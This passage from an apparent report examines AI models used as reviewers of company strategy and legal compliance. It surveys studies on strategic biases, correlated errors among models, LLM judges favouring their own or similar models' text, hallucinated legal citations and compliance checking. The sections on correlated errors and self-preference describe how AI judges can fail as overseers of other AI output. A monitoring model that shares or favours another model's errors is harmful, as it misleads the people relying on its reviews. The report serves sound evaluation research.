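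When ChatGPT didn't have to pick one of two strategies, it often recommended both, such as differentiation and low cost. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap", because the two need conflicting capabilities. A reviewer with the same habit might tell a firm with a clear low-cost plan to add a premium line, which sounds balanced but could ruin the plan.

The study doesn't show that the favored answers were wrong. Romasanta and colleagues treat an even split as neutral, but a good consultant who knew nothing about a company might also recommend long-term investment most of the time. Differentiation may also be the safer default, since only one firm in a market can have the lowest costs. The weak response to context is more worrying, because a startup and a construction firm shouldn't get nearly the same advice. But the article doesn't report whether any company description made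 the unfashionable option clearly right.

The models in this study gave advice and did not review documents, so applying the result to reviewers is an inference, though a reasonable one because firms often use the same products for both jobs. If it holds, an AI reviewer will tend to miss the main weakness of a fashionable plan and raise false alarms about an unfashionable one. The hearing-aid plan undercuts the market leader by €90, so a reviewer might object that the firm should compete on service instead, even if its customers care mostly about price.

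Playing a manager left two of ChatGPT's choices unchanged, but a more partisan role might still have an effect, since a manager has no particular reason to favor the other option. In Camuffo and colleagues' clothing test, playing an environmental activist did change the model's verdict, but it introduced a new bias and didn't make the model more responsive to the facts of the case.

### A battery company run by 34 models

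*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested what models do with a budget rather than what they recommend. In the study, 21 proprietary and 13 open models ran a fictional battery maker in Back Bay Battery, a simulation widely used in business schools.

The player sets prices, sales forecasts and research spending for eight simulated years. Conventional batteries bring in about 80% of revenue at the start, and supercapacitors, an emerging technology, bring in the rest. Conventional battery sales fall around the fourth year, while supercapacitors need several years of funding before many customers want them. Research spending can't exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so a player who neglects conventional batteries can't pay to develop supercapacitors. In the harder mode, the simulation "fires" a player whose sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year or who loses money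 three years in a row.

Some models had learned about the exercise in training. When Allen and McDonald asked six of them how to win at Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched public teaching materials. The researchers therefore renamed the company, its products and its customers, and none of the six could give useful advice about the renamed version.

The overall score combines total profit, total revenue (leaving out the last year's supercapacitor sales) and supercapacitor revenue in the final year. Each is first converted to a number from 0 to 1:

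scaled result = (result − lowest result) ÷ (highest result − lowest result)

The score is the average of the three, so a run with the highest profit and the lowest result on both revenue measures would score (1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.33.

Scores rose from GPT-3.5 to the models of early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, and it, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all beat the average of 249 MBA students playing for the first time. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from the second half of 2025, did worse than both the earlier models and the students. They tended to earn high profits but invested little in supercapacitors. In one run GPT-5 paused all research on them, citing "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements".

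Allen and McDonald acknowledge that overinvestment in the existing business explains only part of the decline. The simulation also fired the newer models earlier, which cut their total revenue. The winner, o3-mini, often invested very little in supercapacitors too, and did well largely because cautious pricing kept it from being fired. o3-mini did noticeably worse in the mode without firing, where GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, came first.

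The prompt only asked the model to make the year's decisions, so a player could reasonably have treated profit as the goal. The two revenue measures in the score overlap, with a correlation of 0.76 across the models' runs, so growth counts for about two-thirds of the total. The students had an advantage because their course covered this kind of dilemma. The experiment therefore shows that some 2025 models leaned strongly towards the existing business, but it is weaker evidence that they were bad strategists. The paper's last runs date from December 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

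ChatGPT's answers seem to conflict with this. It favored exploration when Romasanta and colleagues asked it to choose, yet GPT-5 neglected the new technology in the simulation. Both results may be right, because the tasks were different. In the dilemma, the model chose between two labels, and "exploration" sounds better than "exploitation". In the simulation, it had to take money from a profitable product, face weak early sales and risk being fired. The products differed too, since the article lists ChatGPT separately from GPT-5, which Allen and McDonald used through the programming interface. Nobody has published a test of the same version on both tasks, so this explanation remains a guess.

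If it is right, the material a reviewer receives could change its bias. A director persona reading the hearing-aid memo might welcome the move into a new country, while the same persona also given five years of accounts might see only the cost. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the journal issue that contains the paper, notes that the simulation has no true competition between players. The simulation therefore can't show how well a model predicts a rival's response, which is the competitor persona's main task.

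### Analogies that do not fit

Strategists and models both often use precedent to support their arguments. A reviewer's warning that a plan repeats a famous failure is useful only if a cause of that failure is also present in the plan. Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam (2026), in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, tested whether models and people can distinguish precedents that share a cause with the case at hand from those that only resemble it.

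In the study, 199 business students each read two stories and then solved one of two problems. In one story, a doctor splits a beam of radiation into weaker beams that converge on a tumor, and the same idea solves a factory's supply problem. The other story, about dolphins, illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that remain visible. That story helps with a problem about a personnel department's pilot program. Half of the students got a hint that one of the stories could help. Eight models, including GPT-4 and o3-mini, did the same tasks 16 times under each condition, for 512 trials in all, half of them with the hint.

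Without a hint, 20 of the 107 students said they had used a story, and the story was the right one for 16 of them, so precision was 80%. All 107 had a suitable story available, so recall was only 15%.

With the hint, most models had a recall of about 100%, against 20% to 40% for the students. The students' precision, at 70% to 75%, was higher than that of most models that didn't reason at length before answering, but the best reasoning models matched or exceeded it, reaching up to 90%. Without the hint, most models had precision and recall near zero. The introduction to the journal issue summarizes the models as rarely missing valid analogies, but this is true only after someone has told them to look for one.

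Sen and colleagues suspect that the models treated the hint as an instruction to produce an analogy whether or not it fitted. They classified 84 of the 256 answers given with a hint as misapplied analogies. The reasoning models made mistakes that were harder to spot. Several applied the radiation story to the personnel problem and concluded that the firm should give each department its own training, just as the doctor splits the beam. The argument is coherent but unrelated to the actual problem, survivorship bias.

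A prompt that asks which well-known failure a plan most resembles works much like the hint. It also comes close to a forced-fault instruction, because it assumes the plan resembles one. The study covered only two problems, and most of its models are now old, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern. A safer prompt would ask the reviewer to state what caused the earlier failure, quote the sentence in the plan that shows the same cause, and drop the comparison if there is no such sentence.

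### Wrong answers in common

Shared errors are easier to count on factual questions than shared preferences are, because factual questions have an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| | 349 models, 12,032 questions | 71 models, 14,042 questions |
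|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Same wrong answer, average over all pairs | 42% | 60% |
| Added if both models come from the same company | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both share a base architecture | 7.6 points | not tested |
| Added if both are more accurate than average by one standard deviation | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

Suppose an author model makes ten mistakes on points that the reviewer would also get wrong. If their wrong answers agree 60% of the time, the reviewer would have made the same mistake in six cases and probably won't object to those. In the other four, it may object and propose a different wrong answer.

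These agreement rates are partly due to the questions, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two people would also choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. But some pairs of models agreed far more often than that could explain. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

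The researchers also had 20 models rate how well job applicants fitted vacancies, which is closer to judging a plan. They compared these ratings with their own and measured whether the models deviated in the same direction. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. By the averaging formula given earlier, ten reviewers are worth fewer than two independent ones even at a slightly lower correlation of 0.6. The true figure may be lower than 0.65, because if the human rater misjudged an applicant, every model that judged the applicant correctly would seem to share an error.

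More accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of the questions, even if they have no errors in common. The paper also found that models used as judges favor models similar to themselves. Two better models are still less often wrong on the same question, so a strong reviewer is usually the better choice. But the errors it misses are the ones it is most likely to share with the author.

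Kim and colleagues then used some of the models to judge the others. Every judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underestimated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as an error. A firm that has a weaker model review a stronger model's plan should therefore expect it to flag some parts that are correct.

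### Favoring their own text

Many firms avoid using one model as both author and reviewer because they expect it to favor its own writing. The evidence that models do this is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and every one favored its own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other models did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every model it tested favored its own descriptions of images, and that models built on Alibaba's Qwen mostly favored one another's too. But in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), only 8 of 20 models favored their own text. Nine marked it down, Claude Sonnet 4.5 most of all, and three did neither.

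Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated a model's liking for its own text from its liking for AI text in general. The data came from an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human's description and a model's description of the same product, scientific paper or film. Each of the five also wrote descriptions, so the results form a grid of authors and judges. Żatuchin fitted this equation to it:

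yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is how often judge j chose author i's text over the human's. The average is μ, aᵢ is how much author i's text appeals to all judges, bⱼ is how much judge j likes model-written text, and eᵢⱼ is noise. The term γ applies only when author and judge are the same model, so it measures self-preference separately from aᵢ and bⱼ. In a complete grid, γ is the average for judges reading their own text minus the average for judges reading other models' text. For products, that is 78.8% − 77.5% = 1.3 percentage points.

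Over all three kinds of text, γ was 1.9 points, which is not statistically different from zero, and the study would probably have detected a value of 3.4 points or more. The general preference for model-written text was far larger. The five models, all from 2025 or earlier, chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. A reviewer from another company may therefore be as likely to favor an AI-written memo as the author model would be. The model judges in *Beyond Black Boxes* did not favor AI-assisted strategy texts in this way, so the preference may depend on the task or on how much of the text people wrote.

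The studies may disagree because only some of the texts contain the author's beliefs. Two descriptions of the same lamp rest on the same facts, so a judge has only the style to go on. A medical answer contains what the model takes to be true, and a judge that is the same model will naturally agree with it. Żatuchin makes a similar point about an earlier experiment, in which models chose between passages that stated answers to questions and self-preference was much larger (14.8 points). A strategy memo is full of claims about customers and competitors, so it resembles the medical answers more than the lamp descriptions. This would not explain why nine of the 20 models marked their own text down.

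Authorship labels affect scores on their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models evaluate sets of story requirements chosen from a common list, so that writing style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made the selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. A prompt that tells the reviewer a rival AI wrote the plan may therefore produce a lower score even if the reviewer finds no new problems, so it is better to leave out the author's identity.

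### Using a different model

Switching to a reviewer from another company takes little effort, and it should help with errors that only the author model makes. It also removes any preference the author model has for its own work. But the gain in Kim and colleagues' data is modest. On the smaller set of models, switching companies reduces agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, from around 60%. On the larger set, the reduction is up to 14 points if the base architecture changes as well.

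A panel of several models has the same limit. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of the rejected applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so part of this agreement is sound judgment, but the 20 rankings were far from 20 independent opinions. Reviewers can also all reach the same wrong verdict, as later tests on code show.

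Using a different model as the reviewer helps least with shared strategic preferences, because nearly every system gave much the same answer to six of the seven dilemmas. The exception was exploration versus exploitation. On a plan that depends on that choice, such as entering a new country, a second model could give a different opinion, but the firm would still have to decide which opinion suits its situation.

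### Ordering the unfashionable case

Romasanta and colleagues recommend working against the bias, for example by telling the model to make the strongest possible case for commoditization, but they didn't test this. The tiny effect of their prompts on differentiation and augmentation isn't evidence against it, because those trials measured which option ChatGPT chose, not whether it could argue for the other one, and models can argue for almost anything on request.

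But the model will also argue for a bad option on request. Allen and McDonald added a similar instruction, to maximize revenue from the emerging technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5 and the other models that had neglected supercapacitors improved slightly, but o3-mini and similar models spent so heavily on supercapacitors that they were fired much earlier in the simulation. Average scores fell. An instruction that corrects one model's bias can push another too far, and a firm usually doesn't know which way its own reviewer is biased on a given question.

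A case written on request can therefore help find considerations, but it is nearly useless as a judgment of which option is better. For the hearing-aid maker, the reviewer could write the case for competing on price in one session and the case for competing on service in another. Romasanta and colleagues also suggest separate prompts for each option, because a model that sees both tends to blend them. Each case should list the facts it depends on, such as how many buyers would switch for €90, so that the firm can check them and the board isn't left choosing between two equally fluent essays.

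They also suggest asking for examples of companies that succeeded or failed with each option. This is risky because the models in Sen and colleagues' study readily produced analogies that didn't fit. Like any other precedent, each example needs to be checked for whether the cause of the outcome is also present in the firm's own case.

A firm can also measure its reviewer's bias before relying on it by giving it two versions of a short plan that recommend the same low-price strategy. In one version, customer surveys show that buyers choose on price, and in the other, they show that buyers choose on service. A useful reviewer would object strongly to the second version and mildly or not at all to the first. If it raises the same objections to both, they come from the model's preferences and not from the plan.

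## The regulatory lawyer: objections that can be checked against a text

A legal objection to a strategy can usually be checked against a published text. If a reviewer says a hearing-aid maker needs a licence to sell online, it can name the rule, quote it and apply it to a sentence in the plan, and a person can check each step before the board meets. Commercial objections are harder to check. Whether the firm should compete on price or on service is a matter of judgment, so a reviewer's preference can easily pass for an argument, and nobody can confirm a forecast such as "the market leader will cut its price" on the day of the review. Somebody still has to check the legal findings, and court records show that many lawyers don't.

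### One finding, step by step

Suppose the country the hearing-aid maker wants to enter has a Medical Devices Act 2019 (a fictional law), and the regulator persona returns this finding:

- Passage: "Online sales open in March."
- Rule: section 14(1) of the Medical Devices Act 2019.
- Quotation: "No person may sell a medical device online to a resident without a distance-selling licence."
- Application: the plan covers online sales of medical devices to residents and names no licence, so the first sale in March would break the rule.

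The adjudicator opens the act, compares the words and reads the plan again. The finding can fail at any step:

| Failure | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule doesn't exist | The act ends at section 12 | Opening the act |
| The quotation is wrong | The real section covers only "prescription" devices | Searching the act for the quoted words |
| The rule is out of date | An amendment replaced the licence with a simple registration | The official current version, read for the launch date |
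| The rule belongs to another jurisdiction | The act is the law of the firm's home country | The act's title and territorial scope |
| The rule doesn't apply | Section 3 exempts firms that already hold a manufacturing licence | The definitions and exemptions, and the firm's own records |

Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a section exists and what it contains. Checking for an exemption takes longer and often requires a lawyer, because the exemption may be in another section or another act that the quoted sentence doesn't mention. An objection that fails a check can still point to a real problem. If an amendment replaced the licence with a registration, for example, the objection is wrong as written, but the plan doesn't mention registration. The adjudicator should correct such an objection instead of deleting it.

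### Invented authorities in court

Around 2023, legal research companies began to advertise AI tools as avoiding hallucinations, meaning invented content. The tools first search a library of real legal documents and give the results to the model, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) was the first test of these products with a method registered in advance. It found that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without a legal library but far more often than the advertising had promised.

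Those products have changed since, but legal research tools still appear in court decisions about invented authorities. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Two entries from late April 2026 list a LexisNexis product as the tool. One filing contained seven fabricated cases and the other contained three.

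The database held 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology company. The flow of new cases may be slowing. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. But Charlotin adds decisions as people find them, so the fall may turn out smaller. The database also omits errors that no court noticed.

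Looking up the cited case is enough to catch most of the errors. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) breaks down 3,609 errors: 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. Outdated law is rarely reported. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) counts just over 30 instances of outdated advice and 15 of repealed laws, against about 1,500 of fabricated case law. The difference probably reflects what judges notice more than which errors models make. A judge who looks up an invented case finds nothing, but a repealed section looks normal to anyone who doesn't check its date.

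In one of these cases, the review succeeded but the revision failed. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who had written a brief with Claude. A law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the original decisions, and the lawyer paid a $1,000 fine. Nobody had compared the corrected quotations with the sources before filing. Likewise, if the author model rewrites the licence paragraph of the hearing-aid plan, the adjudicator has to check the new version against the act again.

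### Models that check citations

A second model can do some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took 1,000 excerpts from American appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted citation errors in half of them. They added 300 short statements of what a case had decided, which models had written for an earlier study and which were mostly wrong. Some of the AI reviewers could search legal databases and the web.

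| Reviewer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 with search | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with search | 76.1% | 62.8% |

Search raised GPT-5's recall by 26 points. A firm could reasonably choose either searching reviewer, since GPT-5 leaves fewer errors in the document and Claude wastes much less of the adjudicator's time. GPT-5 with search caught 95% of the altered quotations and 83% of the misrepresented rulings, but only 53% of the wrong page references. Page numbers for many American decisions are available only in commercial databases, so the reviewer often had nothing to check them against.

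The same gap in the sources caused false alarms. The test contained 132 genuine citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A regulator persona given an extract of the Medical Devices Act could make the same mistake, reporting that a section the plan relies on doesn't exist when it is only missing from the extract. The prompt should tell the reviewer to report such a section as "not in the attached text".

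In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations the cited page, so they didn't have to search for it, and asked whether it supported the claim. When Verma swapped in a different case, they detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When the case was right and only the page was wrong, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. The wrong page usually dealt with the same dispute, and the models treated the shared topic as support.

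GPT-5 had the text in front of it, yet in about two-thirds of the errors it missed, it claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that wasn't there. Among the missed errors in passages containing a direct quotation, 92% involved quoted words that appeared nowhere on the page. An ordinary text search would have caught those without any judgment.

Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words on the page and to judge whether the page supported the claim, not whether the topic matched. Recall and false alarms both rose for every model. The table applies Verma's rates for court opinions to a hypothetical set of 100 citations, 10 of which point to the wrong page.

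| Model | Errors caught, ordinary prompt | Errors caught, stricter prompt | False alarms, ordinary prompt | False alarms, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.8 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 20.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 | 7.8 | 10.7 | 32.8 |

The stricter prompt was a good tradeoff for Claude, but it led Gemini to catch only two more errors while raising 22 more false alarms. The instruction mostly made the models more likely to flag any citation, including good ones, and the size of that increase varied by model.

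### Breaches and missing clauses

The hearing-aid plan cites no law, so a regulator reviewing it has a harder job than a citation checker. The regulator has to notice what is wrong or missing and then find the rule that applies.

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, tested models on more than 7,500 contracts in which a model had planted flaws, such as ambiguous terms or missing clauses that the law requires. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall of the four models. On one set of commercial contracts, it flagged 92% of those with a legally significant omission, but 49% of the contracts it flagged actually had one. About half the contracts in that test were flawed, which implies that it also flagged about 95% of the sound ones.

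When the models had to name the law that a flaw broke, even the best was right less than 14% of the time. Their explanations scored about 4 out of 5 for clarity but mostly between 1.5 and 2.5 for completeness. All four models were small or are now old, and other AI models graded the answers, so the exact figures matter less than the combination of clear writing and wrong law, which also gets lawyers fined.

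Newer models are better, though an open-ended legal review remains difficult. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which introduces a model of the same name specialized in Japanese law, includes Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison. Opus received a business scenario and one clause from the other side's contract, and had to list the risks for its client. It covered 48% of the points on checklists drawn from the official commentary, with Opus itself as the grader. When it wrote a whole contract from a list of agreed terms, it scored 98%. The list probably explains much of the difference, because in the review Opus had to think of the items itself.

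AI reviewers also do well when they check a text against fixed requirements. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (2025) reports 91% precision and 100% recall at finding sentences in patent filings that break drafting rules. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) compared language models with an older program that matches patterns of words. The best model setup had an F1 of 89.9% at finding breaches of the EU's data protection law in companies' privacy policies, against 68.7% for the program, partly because the models recognized requirements that were worded unusually.

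*ComplianceNLP* (2026) comes closest to a firm's own situation. It describes a system that compares a financial institution's policies with new regulations. Over four months and 9,847 regulatory updates, the system's precision was 90.7%, and analysts needed 15 minutes per update instead of 47. It also found 24 genuine gaps that the manual process had not yet flagged. The paper estimates recall at 96%, but that figure is less reliable because it leaves out any gaps that both the system and the analysts missed.

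Models sometimes miss clauses that a contract contains and sometimes report clauses that it lacks. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models reported "no related clause" when the contract had one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 1.1% of the time, GPT-4.1 7%, and one small open model more than 30%. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) also measured the opposite error, on 510 contracts. GPT-5.2 reported a clause in 11.8% of the cases where the contract had none, and it got the content wrong in about half of the clauses it correctly detected.

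*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied the same weakness in AI-written notes of medical consultations. One of its two best methods first lists every fact in the transcript and then gives a verdict on each. This replaces a vague search for gaps with a series of small questions. A strategy memo has no transcript, but the statute can take its place. In one session, the reviewer would list everything the Medical Devices Act requires of an online seller, with section numbers. In another, it would mark each item as present in the hearing-aid plan, absent or not applicable. A person can check the list once and use it for every later plan.

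### Attaching the statute

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence for giving an AI reviewer the text of the rule. A model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems, some of which broke the EU's AI Act. Three people with legal training scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with a particular article of the Act. Ten models then did the same with the article in front of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

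Some models were much too lenient. OpenAI's o3-mini gave a higher score than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and a lower one on only 2%. When Marino and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", it became less lenient, but its agreement with the experts got worse on all three other measures. A regulator persona told to be ruthless would probably mark down compliant passages as well as noncompliant ones.

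A right answer still doesn't prove that the model used the statute. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five open models cases from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, then changed the rule but not the case. Deleting the rule changed 5% of the verdicts. Reversing its obligations, so that "must" became "must not", changed 7%, and swapping in a rule from an unrelated field changed 8%. Yet four of the five models were 90% to 92% accurate with the original rule.

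Many of the cases could be decided from the facts alone. In the minority where deleting the rule turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, swapping the rule changed the verdict 73% to 100% of the time, so the models could use a rule when they needed it. The standard prompt also cut each rule off after 300 characters, which may have removed the words that mattered. Sadhu and colleagues then gave the models the full rule and made them quote the most relevant clause before giving a verdict. No model improved significantly, and one got 2.8 points worse on the cases where verdicts had depended least on the rule. The models were small or dated, and stronger ones may read more carefully, but a quotation in a finding is weak evidence that the quoted words produced the objection.

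The hearing-aid maker can run this experiment on its own reviewer by sending the plan to the regulator persona twice, the second time with "no person may sell" changed to "any person may sell" in the attached act. If the reviewer still objects that the plan lacks a licence, the objection comes from a general expectation that medical sales need one. That expectation is often right, but it isn't enough reason for the firm to pay for a licence.

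Quotations are still worth requiring because the adjudicator can check them with a text search, which is much more reliable than a model's own assurance that it has checked them.

Attached rules can also be out of date, as in the Indian accountants' prompt that still points to a replaced tax act. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether models notice this. It used internet standards, which newer standards replace much as new laws replace old ones. Each model saw an answer that cited a replaced standard, along with the opening summaries of the old and new standards. Sometimes it also saw a line from a register giving the old standard's status. For 24 of the answers, the register wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

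| Model | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the register's "in force" | Caught with a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Every model did worse with the extra line, even though the evidence against it was on the same page. Changing the line to the true statement "no replacement recorded" didn't restore the detections the models had lost. The warning restored most of them for three of the models, but also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced. With a correct register, every model caught nearly everything, though a simple lookup in the register would have done the same without a model.

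Statutes are messier than internet standards, because an amendment often changes one subsection and leaves the rest, but the same practical lesson probably applies. The firm should attach any amending acts along with the current Medical Devices Act, and it should leave out labels such as "current version" unless somebody has verified them.

### What the attached rules leave out

A reviewer without web search will miss a recent amendment that nobody attached. Search helps with published changes, but much of what decides a regulatory question is unpublished or known only inside the firm.

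Regulators give informal guidance in meetings and phone calls. The medical-device regulator's staff might tell every applicant that a licence currently takes nine months, which would rule out a March launch even for a firm that applied today. Regulators also choose which breaches to pursue. They might ignore sellers with a few thousand customers, or they might have just decided to make an example of one. A model playing the regulator's lawyer will readily describe such priorities if asked, but without a source its answer is a guess, even if it sounds official.

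Marino and colleagues point out that compliance assessments usually involve a long exchange between lawyers, technical staff and regulators, whereas their test involves a single reading of one document. Their human experts could consult outside sources and still disagreed fairly often. The AI Act was new, no court had interpreted it, and the technical standards meant to spell out its requirements were unfinished. When the law is that unsettled, a reviewer who confidently finds a breach may be relying on a reasonable interpretation that the regulator doesn't share.

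*Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025) tested models on app code against several countries' privacy laws, including Brazil's and Canada's, and found that the same model's results varied by jurisdiction. A firm that has found its AI reviewer reliable on its own country's rules therefore has to test it again before trusting it on another country's.

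Some findings also depend on facts about the firm. If a subsidiary already holds the distance-selling licence, the finding about section 14(1) is a false alarm, and reading the law wouldn't reveal that. The regulator prompt can allow for this by asking for two lists. The first would contain breaches, each with a rule, a quotation and a passage from the plan. The second would contain questions that the attached texts can't answer, each with the person or office that could answer it: the regulator's licensing desk for the waiting time, a local lawyer for current enforcement, and the firm's company secretary for the licences it already holds.

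## Paper review: what an expert role changes in a critique

A research paper and a strategy memo both use evidence and assumptions to argue for a conclusion, so a reviewer of either has to ask whether the evidence supports the conclusion and what the text omits. They differ mainly in how much of the evidence is in the text. A paper reports finished work and prints most of its methods and results, so a careful reader can check a lot from the paper alone. A memo proposes something the firm hasn't done yet, and its success depends on customers, rivals and facts such as spare factory capacity that may appear nowhere in the memo. A model that reviews papers well may therefore still review strategy badly.

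Papers are still worth studying because the large machine-learning conferences publish their reviews. About four experts criticize each paper in writing, so researchers can compare a model's critique with several human critiques of the same paper. Human reviewers disagree and make mistakes, so their reviews aren't a definitive standard, but no comparable collection exists for strategy memos.

### What people and models criticize

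In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from two of these conferences. The prompt gave every model the same headings: novelty, technical quality, significance, clarity, reproducibility and other matters. But for nearly all the models, clarity made up a much smaller share of criticisms than it did for human reviewers, with a gap of 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 20 for GPT-5-mini. Several models criticized reproducibility more, meaning whether a paper gives enough detail for others to repeat the work. In a strategy review, the same pattern would produce many requests for more detail and few warnings that a director won't be able to follow the argument.

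The scores depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.3-70B rated papers from the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 1.81 points higher than the human reviewers did on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4 rated them 0.54 points lower. A firm that switched from one model to the other would see its scores change by more than two points, even without using personas.

*PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most common terms in human reviews with those in reviews by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. "Theoretical" was the most common term for all three models, while human reviewers wrote most about methods, results and performance. The models may only have been repeating their instructions, since the prompt asked for a thorough assessment of "theoretical contributions".

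In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) split the reviews of 11,560 ICLR 2025 submissions into single points and sorted the weaknesses by type. Some were local, such as a missing detail or a doubtful procedure. Others were high-order, meaning problems with the paper's concepts, assumptions, contribution or treatment of its own limits. For the hearing-aid maker, a local weakness might be that the support budget has no breakdown. A high-order one might be that the plan doesn't explain why people would buy a hearing aid without seeing a clinician.

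The researchers tested Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, with two prompts and compared its reviews of 600 papers with the human reviews. The plain prompt followed the conference's instructions to reviewers. The expert prompt asked for the same output but put more emphasis on the importance of the problem, robustness, other possible explanations, and the fit between claims, methods and evidence, so it changed the criteria at least as much as the role.

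| | Human reviewers | Gemma, plain prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weaknesses that are high-order | 0.446 | 0.377 | 0.406 |
| Depth of argument, from 1 to 5 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Share of weaknesses that are high-order and reasoned | 0.088 | 0.116 | 0.377 |
| Share of questions that guide a revision | 0.437 | 0.364 | 0.307 |

A criticism scores 1 for depth if it only asserts something, 2 if it cites evidence and 3 if it explains why the evidence matters. The top two scores go to criticisms that add background support or address a counterargument. The expert prompt closed less than half of the gap in high-order weaknesses but raised the depth of argument to nearly twice the human level. It mostly added formality, and it made the questions less useful for revising the paper.

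The share of high-order weaknesses may also overstate the benefit of the expert prompt, because Gemma listed fewer than 8 weaknesses per paper with that prompt and about 13 with the plain one. If the 600 papers are typical of the rest, Gemma listed about three high-order weaknesses per paper with the expert prompt and about five with the plain one. The expert reviews would then be shorter and better argued but raise fewer of the most important objections.

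The large jump in depth is less certain than the table suggests because Gemma also sorted the criticisms. People labeled a sample of 300 points, and for the weaknesses they agreed with Gemma 78% of the time on whether a point was high-order, but only 65% of the time on whether it was reasoned. A second model, Qwen3-32B, agreed with people much more often. None of these measures shows whether a criticism was correct, so a board could receive a critique that looks more authoritative but is no more accurate.

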